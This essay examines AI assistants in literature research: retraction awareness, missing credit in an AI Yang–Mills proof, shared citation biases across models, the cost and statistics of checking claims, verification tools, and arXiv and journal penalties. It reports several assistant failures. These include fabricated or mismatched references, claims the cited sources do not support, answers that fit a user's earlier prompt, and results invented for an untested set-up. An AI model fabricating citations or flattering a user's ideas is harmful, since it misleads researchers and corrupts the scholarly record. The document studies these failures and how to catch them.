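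The team did not ask ChatGPT about retractions in the quality test, because an ordinary user wouldn't. Hammer (2026) did ask, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Between June and September 2025, Hammer asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, starting with a general overview of the topic and ending with whether and why the journal had retracted the article. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not answer all five correctly for any article. Hammer suggests that they may rely on databases that are slow to pick up retractions.

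The scoring was strict, since it counted "heavily criticized" as wrong when the right answer was "retracted". The overviews, which are more relevant to a first pass, included the retracted article without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases, depending on the tool. Ten of the articles were the most cited retracted papers on record, so they were the kind of famous paper that assistants favour. Both studies used tools from 2025, and newer ones with better search may do better, but looking up a paper on the publisher's website takes only a minute.

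### Credit for earlier work

Omissions also affect the people whose work is missing. In 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five specialists, chaired by the physicist David Gross, an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A computer can settle whether such a proof is valid, so the committee's harder task was to establish what it proved. The committee set stronger tests of its own, which the proof passed. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

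The statement does not say whether the AI failed to find this work, used it from memory without a reference, or found it and left it out. Whatever the cause, checking the proof could not reveal the omission, because a proof can be complete even when its reference list is missing relevant work. It took people who knew the literature to notice. A newcomer who cites from an assistant's reading list can unknowingly pass on the same kind of omission.

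### When everyone uses the same assistants

Human research assistants also miss papers, but different people tend to miss different ones. A reader commenting on a Substack post by Mike Caulfield argues that the leading AI systems are few and much alike, so it is as if everyone had hired the same research assistant. If that assistant had a blind spot about leopards, the reader writes, everyone's research would too.

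Suppose ten researchers study the same question and each has a 70 percent chance of missing a certain paper. If they search independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 percent. If they all rely on the same list, the chance is 70 percent.

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested how similar the models' choices of papers to cite are. They collected 120 papers on a single topic in machine learning, none obscure or famous. Each prompt gave a model 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and asked for a short review or opinion piece citing no more than ten. The prompts included the real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors, shuffled dates and no citation counts. This design ruled out search and most signs of fame as explanations for the choices.

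All 11 models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, cited some papers far more often than chance would explain. The 12 papers each model cited most received 23 to 30 percent of its citations, compared with about 16 percent under random choice. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper appeared in about 30 prompts. If a model picked 10 of 30 papers at random for each prompt, the chance of it missing a given paper 30 times would be (2/3)<sup>30</sup>, or about 5 in a million.

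The models largely shared these preferences, and they favoured papers on core methods and theory over applied work. The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65, and it was only slightly higher for models from the same company. Using several models therefore helped only partly. An equal mix of all 11 removed 28 percent of the excess concentration, and the best mix removed less than half. Switching to the least concentrated model removed about 40 percent.

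Eight human experts did the same task for 53 of the prompts, and their combined choices looked random. One person did most of the work, so this is limited evidence about experts in general. It also matters for the physics study, because if experts who see the same 30 abstracts show no consistent preference, there may often be no single right selection for an assistant to match.

In trial runs without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference. A user who asks for the ten most important papers is therefore more likely to be affected by the shared preference than one who asks for everything relevant and then chooses.

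Alemohammad and colleagues found strong agreement between models choosing citations from papers they were given. Pykälä and Kaski found that even one deep research system rarely cites the same page twice, but that system also had to find its pages on the open web. The two findings are compatible because chance in the search can give two users different lists, and a shared preference can still bias both lists in the same direction.

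It is less clear whether the range of work researchers cite is narrowing. Alemohammad and colleagues measured choices among papers on one topic, not published reference lists. Other evidence points towards a wider range. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7 to 10 percent of the time, while the models chose such work less than 2 percent of the time. These figures cover only the minority of citations that the researchers could place in a co-author network. infoDOCKET's *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) summarises a comparison in which most generative search engines drew on a wider range of sources than Google's ordinary search.

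An assistant can broaden each researcher's reading while narrowing the range of papers a whole field reads. Suppose 100 researchers each used to cite five papers by close colleagues, with no overlap, for a total of 500 papers. An assistant now leads each of them to five papers by strangers, so each reads beyond their own circle. But if all the suggestions come from the same 50 papers, the group now cites only 50 papers instead of 500. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to count the different works a whole field cites before and after its members began using assistants.

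## How to check a first pass, and what checking costs

How much a user checks should depend on what they will do with each part of the assistant's answer. A useless search term wastes a minute, but a false claim in a grant application can do damage. Few answers need every sentence verified, which would mean doing much of the research by hand.

| What the user takes from the answer | How to check it | Rough time |
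|---|---|---|
| Search terms | Try them in a database | 2 minutes |
| Definitions | Compare them with a textbook or review article | 5 minutes each |
| A reading list | Open each reference by its identifier and compare the title and authors | 30 seconds each |
| A claim to rely on | Find the passage in the source that supports it | 10 minutes each |
| A claim about the whole literature | Follow citations and search a database | An hour or more |

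The 30-second figure comes from the UBC School of Population and Public Health's *AI-Assisted Literature Work*, a workshop guide for researchers. The other times are only illustrative.

### Checking a sample answer

Suppose someone asks whether diet can stop their fingers turning white in the cold, and an assistant gives this invented answer:

> White fingers in the cold are a sign of Raynaud's phenomenon, which rheumatologists treat. It is "primary" when it occurs alone and "secondary" when another disease causes it. Fish oil is an established treatment. In a 1989 trial, it prevented attacks in 32 patients (reference 1). It works by making the blood less viscous (reference 2). There is little other research on diet.

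Reference 1 is the real trial from Albany Medical College. Reference 2, which is made up for this example, has the title "Fish oil and blood viscosity in Raynaud's phenomenon" and a DOI.

The user first searches a medical database for "Raynaud's phenomenon" and reads the first ten titles. If the titles are about fingers that turn white in the cold, the term works. The user should also check that the articles describe people in the user's situation.

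The definition of "secondary" is too narrow. A textbook would also list some drugs and years of work with vibrating tools as possible causes of the secondary form. If the user works with a chainsaw, this correction changes which literature to read.

The next step is to check the references. The DOI of reference 1 leads to the trial. The DOI of reference 2 leads to a real article, but its title, "Fish oil and blood viscosity in patients with heart disease", and its authors don't match the reference. Someone who checked only that the link worked would have missed this.

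The UBC guide describes a real case of this, in which ChatGPT's deep research tool cited a 2025 paper with the correct DOI, journal, volume and issue. According to the citation, the paper compared neural networks with the "High-dimensional Propensity Score Algorithm", a statistical method that the prompt had asked about, but the paper actually compares them with a different method, TMLE. Only one of the three people listed as authors had written the paper. The guide's rule is to open the DOI and compare the title and author list with the citation, which it says would have caught every citation error in its test.

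The user then looks for the passage behind each claim that matters. The guide suggests marking each claim as verified, ambiguous, not found or in conflict with the source, and then accepting, correcting or rejecting it. The claim that fish oil "prevented attacks in 32 patients" conflicts with the trial, because some of the 32 took a placebo and the doctors concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the spasm. The trial also doesn't show that fish oil is an "established treatment". The claim about viscosity is ambiguous, because an article on heart disease can show that fish oil makes blood less viscous, but not that this is how it helps people with Raynaud's.

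Finding the right word in a paper doesn't verify a claim about the paper. In the UBC test, one tool reported that a study had evaluated a method called C-TMLE. The paper mentions C-TMLE but the study never evaluated it, so a text search would have seemed to confirm the claim. Another tool found the right table but reported 0.81 as 0.79. For any number that matters, the user needs to read the row and column headings as well as the number.

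The question may contain an error too. The guide's author gave 25 systems a paper and asked for a result from a set-up that the study had never tested. Nineteen systems answered that the result did not exist. Two gave a number before mentioning the problem, and four answered as if the study had tested the set-up.

The claim at the end of the sample answer, that there is little other research on diet, has no reference to check. The user can test it by tracing citations from the 1989 trial and searching a database under several names for the condition and the treatment.

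Comparing the assistant's list with a known one gives a rough measure of coverage. The UBC guide's author asked four deep research tools for every paper comparing the propensity score algorithm with machine learning, then checked the results against 14 central papers. The longest list had about 80 entries and included all 14. The others had about 17, 11 and 9 entries and included 11, 9 and 7 of the central papers. The longest list also had the most confirmed citation errors, so a tool can do well on coverage and badly on accuracy. A newcomer without such a list can use the works that a recent review discusses at length. If the assistant found only a few of these, it probably missed many other papers too.

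After these checks, the part of the sample answer about fish oil shrinks to one sentence: in one trial with 32 patients, fish oil seemed to help people with Raynaud's phenomenon tolerate cold. The user should save the prompt, the date, the model's name and the decision on each claim, because the same question may get a different answer next time.

### What checking costs

Suppose a first pass takes 10 hours without an assistant. With an assistant, the user gets an answer in half an hour and wants to rely on 30 of its claims. If each claim takes 10 minutes to trace, checking takes 5 hours and the user saves 10 − 0.5 − 5 = 4.5 hours.

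In general, the saving in hours is

*U* − *A* − *nc*/60,

where *U* is the time without the assistant, *A* is the time spent with it, *n* is the number of claims to check and *c* is the minutes per claim. The other numbers stay the same in this table:

| Minutes per claim | Hours spent checking | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 19 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 25 | 12.5 | −3 |

The assistant no longer saves time once checking takes 19 minutes a claim. A specialist who knows the papers might need three minutes, but a newcomer who has to get hold of an article, learn its terms and work out which table matters could easily need more than 19.

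The number of claims matters just as much. In the 2025 test of deep research systems, Gemini's reports averaged about 136 citations. Tracing them all at 10 minutes each would take almost 23 hours, so hardly anyone would do it. If only eight claims affect what the user does next, checking those takes 80 minutes, and the user still saves more than 8 of the original 10 hours. Users can therefore save time by asking for a short answer, or by deciding which claims matter before checking any.

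The calculation leaves out the time needed to replace a claim that fails its check, which may be an hour. It also leaves out what someone learns about the field by reading for 10 hours and may not learn by checking isolated claims for 5.

A recent survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK gives some idea of how much time scientists spend on checking. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science* that AI saves scientists nearly seven hours a week. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) explains that this is the average for those who reported a net saving, so the average for all 637 may be lower.

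Mihai Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is 1 hour 45 minutes, enough to trace about ten claims at 10 minutes each, and a tenth is 42 minutes, enough for about four. These figures cover every use of AI in research, including writing code, so the time spent checking literature work is presumably shorter.

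The survey has other weaknesses. The scientists estimated their own savings, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Many of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI tools.

The survey also suggests that AI moves work to later stages of research. About 44 percent of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A first pass can create a similar backlog of unread papers, because an assistant can list 50 papers in minutes but the user reads no faster than before.

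### Why spot checks fail

Checking a sample of the references seems like an obvious way to save time. If a share *q* of the references is false and the user checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false reference is about

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If 5 percent of the references are false, a user who checks 20 at random has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of finding at least one false reference. More than a third of the time, the user would find nothing wrong and trust a list that contains false references.

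| Share of references that are false | 5 checks | 20 checks | 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The formula assumes a long list. If the list has only 40 references and two are false, 20 checks find at least one false reference 76 percent of the time.

A random check can find one false reference and miss others. If five references in a list of 100 are false, checking 20 at random finds one on average and has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding all five. A check that finds none is also weaker evidence of a sound list than it seems. If 14 percent of a long list were false, 20 random checks would find no false references about one time in 20.

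Spot checks are better for rejecting a bad list than for approving a good one. If one of the first five references doesn't exist, the user can discard the list and switch to another tool after a few minutes' work. If all five exist, the user should still check every reference they plan to use, starting with recent and rarely cited papers, because models get the details of those wrong most often.

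### Tools that look up records

Software can do part of the checking. Rao and Callison-Burch found that only half of the models' reference entries were correct in every field. They also tested a remedy called clibib, which takes a DOI or another identifier and fetches the publisher's record through a server belonging to the reference manager Zotero. No language model writes the record, so none can invent a page number. Entering a DOI in Zotero itself gives much the same result.

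In the best version of the test, the model first wrote an entry as usual, then received the clibib record and corrected its entry field by field. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent, and only 0.8 percent of the initially correct fields became wrong. When GPT-5 and Claude had to run the lookup themselves while searching, 4.8 percent of their correct fields became wrong.

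The 78.3 percent figure is probably higher than an ordinary user would get. In that version, the lookup started from the web address, DOI or title stored in the benchmark, so it began with the right paper. A user may have only the DOI that the assistant supplied, and if that DOI belongs to another paper, clibib will return an accurate record of the wrong paper. The researchers had also used clibib to collect many of the correct answers, so the tool was partly scored against its own records. When the models had to find the identifiers themselves, the share of fully correct entries rose from 46 to 69 percent for GPT-5 and from 53 to 70 percent for Claude.

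clibib is also better at filling gaps than at catching false details. In the test where the models ran the lookups, it corrected 49 percent of the missing fields but only 18 percent of the invented ones and 15 percent of those taken from another work. About 11 percent of the lookups found no record, and in AI research, where many papers are preprints or workshop papers, 18 percent found none.

Other tools check a whole reference list against databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex. In a 2026 article for the Singapore Management University library, Tay describes using one, Scholar Sidekick, on 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind. It confidently matched 93 and flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty records. Some records had no DOI, and others gave the title of an earlier version.

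False alarms like these matter most when few references are fabricated. Suppose a checker flags every fabricated reference and also 7 percent of the real ones. In a list of 100 references with five fabricated, it flags about 12, of which five are fabricated. In a list of 1,000 with four fabricated, it flags about 74, of which only four are fabricated. The user still saves time by checking 74 references by hand instead of 1,000, but a flag alone doesn't show that a reference is fabricated.

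Tay found no fabricated references because academic search tools of this kind can prevent most of them. He explains that a tool can give each paper it retrieves a label, such as R1, and have the model cite only labels. Ordinary code then checks that each label belongs to a retrieved paper and inserts the reference. This prevents invented references as long as the database contains no fake records, but the model can still cite R1 for a claim that isn't in R1.

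### Asking a second model

Some users ask another model to check whether a source supports a claim. Tay mentions SemanticCite, a tool that compares claims with the full text of the cited papers and classifies each claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. He adds that no method can guarantee that a summary is completely faithful to its source.

Rao and Callison-Burch had a Gemini model judge the reference details that fixed rules could not settle, such as a title that partly matched. A human annotator agreed with the model on 80.4 percent of a sample of 521. These were the harder details to check, but judging whether a paper supports a claim is usually harder still.

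Suppose a second model checks an answer containing 30 claims, three of them false, and judges both true and false claims correctly 80 percent of the time. It would flag all three false claims only about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 51 percent), and it would also flag five or six of the 27 true ones. The result will be worse if the two models share a misconception.

The second model should also work in a new session, where it doesn't have access to the user's own ideas. The UBC guide's author asked a model how three papers used a statistical method called LASSO. In a new chat, it gave a superficial summary, but in a chat where the author had mentioned a particular theoretical idea one prompt earlier, it gave an expert-sounding account based on that idea. A user who had forgotten the earlier prompt might have mistaken this account for independent confirmation of the idea.

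The second model is safer to use for finding passages than for judging claims. The user asks it to quote the sentence that supports each claim, searches the paper for those exact words to check that the quotation is real, and reads the surrounding text to decide what it means. If this cuts the time per claim from 10 minutes to 4, checking 30 claims takes 2 hours instead of 5.

### Who can check

Aaron Tay argues that librarians should discourage undergraduates with little or no research experience from using tools that do much of a literature review for them. He compares this to keeping calculators from children until they have learned arithmetic, but thinks the case for waiting is stronger here because calculators are mature and these tools are more like the first prototypes. In his view, people who have already done research the usual way can tell a good review from a bad one, and most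 know at least one subject well enough to test a tool on it. He also remembers first-year students who chose their argument and then looked for references to support it, a practice these tools make easier.

The opposing argument is that newcomers gain the most from orientation. A specialist already knows what the field is called and which papers matter, so an assistant's overview saves them little. The cost formula gives this some support. Suppose there are 30 claims to check. A specialist would need 4 hours without the assistant, or 3 minutes to check each claim with it. A newcomer would need 20 hours without the assistant, or 25 minutes per claim with it. The specialist saves 2 hours and the newcomer saves 7, despite checking far more slowly.

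These numbers are invented, and the evidence that newcomers gain most consists mainly of individual cases. Tay has mixed views on tools that run many searches in a row. They give good results even when the user doesn't know the right keywords, but someone who relies on them may never learn to search. He also acknowledges that many librarians think students already use such tools and need training in them.

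The newcomer in this example saves 7 hours after spending 12.5 on checking, but most people seem to check very little. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses browsing by a panel of Google users. When a results page included an AI Overview, users clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1 percent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of these visits, compared with 15 percent when the page had no overview. Many everyday searches need no checking, so researchers may well open sources more often than these users did.

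People rarely open sources in conversations with assistants. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over about 22 percent of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12 percent, the highest rates of the systems tested. Most satisfaction scores were above 4, and participants often accepted answers without looking at the references, even from systems whose references were less accurate. Tay's essay *Things I am still wondering about generative AI + Search in 2024* points to earlier evidence that people tend to rate answers with inaccurate citations as fluent and useful.

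Spending longer on an answer may not help if the reader doesn't open the links. In the large experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants spent more time on their first answer when it came with references. The researchers expected them to notice invalid links and trust those answers less, but found no significant effect. This is indirect evidence, since someone could notice a bad link and still trust the answer.

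Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers, part of the GhostCite study, in which 41.5 percent said they copied reference entries without checking them. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when a task needed more expertise. The study, which OpenAI staff co-wrote, measured what scientists asked ChatGPT to do, so it doesn't show how often they opened a source themselves.

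Even careful experts can miss fabricated references. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, Lin (林, 2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, who led the audit of such references that was published in *The Lancet*, became interested in the subject after making this mistake himself. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and, because he studies AI and knew about hallucinations, had checked all the references. After several rounds of revision, an editor questioned one of them, which the chatbot had added and which cited a work that did not exist.

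Neither account makes clear whether the false reference was already there when Topaz checked the list. If the chatbot added it later, even a perfect check would have missed it. Anyone who lets an assistant edit a text should therefore compare the reference lists before and after the edit, and do the final check after the last AI edit.

Topaz's expertise did not prevent the error, but a second reader caught it. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, inexperienced authors had more hallucinated references, although comparing a title with the page behind a DOI takes no knowledge of the field. With some effort, a newcomer can also find the passage that is supposed to support a claim. Judging whether later work has overturned a result, or whether a list leaves out one side of a dispute, requires expertise. After doing the simpler checks, a newcomer could show a specialist one page with the main claims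 and papers and ask what is missing. This might take the specialist ten minutes, much less than explaining the whole field.

### What journals and archives require

A false reference in private notes does little harm, but an author who carries it into a paper is responsible for it. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output (statement reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). He writes that each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper, however they produced it, and that when there is such evidence, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

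Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and a model's instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment, according to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describes the penalty as a way of enforcing existing rules, and says arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv would leave the main penalty to the collaboration.

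Accounts differ slightly on what happens after the year. Tay writes that a peer-reviewed journal or conference must first accept any further submission. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier in July that authors can ask for reinstatement and that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases". The restriction then typically ends after three such papers.

*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The rule also requires a high standard of proof. Although a reference to a paper that doesn't exist is strong evidence that nobody checked it, citing a real paper for something it doesn't say could be an honest misreading, so the rule is unlikely to reach many unsupported citations.

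Journals and publishers mostly deal with fabricated references after publication. Tay describes a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article it retracted after reports that 12 of the 14 references did not exist. But Topaz told Lin that 98.4 percent of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted when his team did its audit.

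Editors and integrity specialists disagree about how severe the penalty for a hallucinated reference should be. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract any paper that contains one, partly because this might lead authors to check more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on the role the citation plays in supporting the paper's results. Bauchner and Rivara's rule would be easier to apply, but it could require journals to retract a sound clinical trial because of one false reference in its introduction.

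Topaz's team wants checks before publication instead. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes the audit's claim that "routine automated verification" can catch fabricated references in time. Topaz told Lin that journals should run these checks before peer review, and that the technology is ready but the main obstacles are cost and established routines. His team's system reached 91 percent accuracy after human reviewers checked its results, and the hardest part was avoiding false alarms. Journals that adopt such systems would still need someone to look at each flagged reference before accusing an author.
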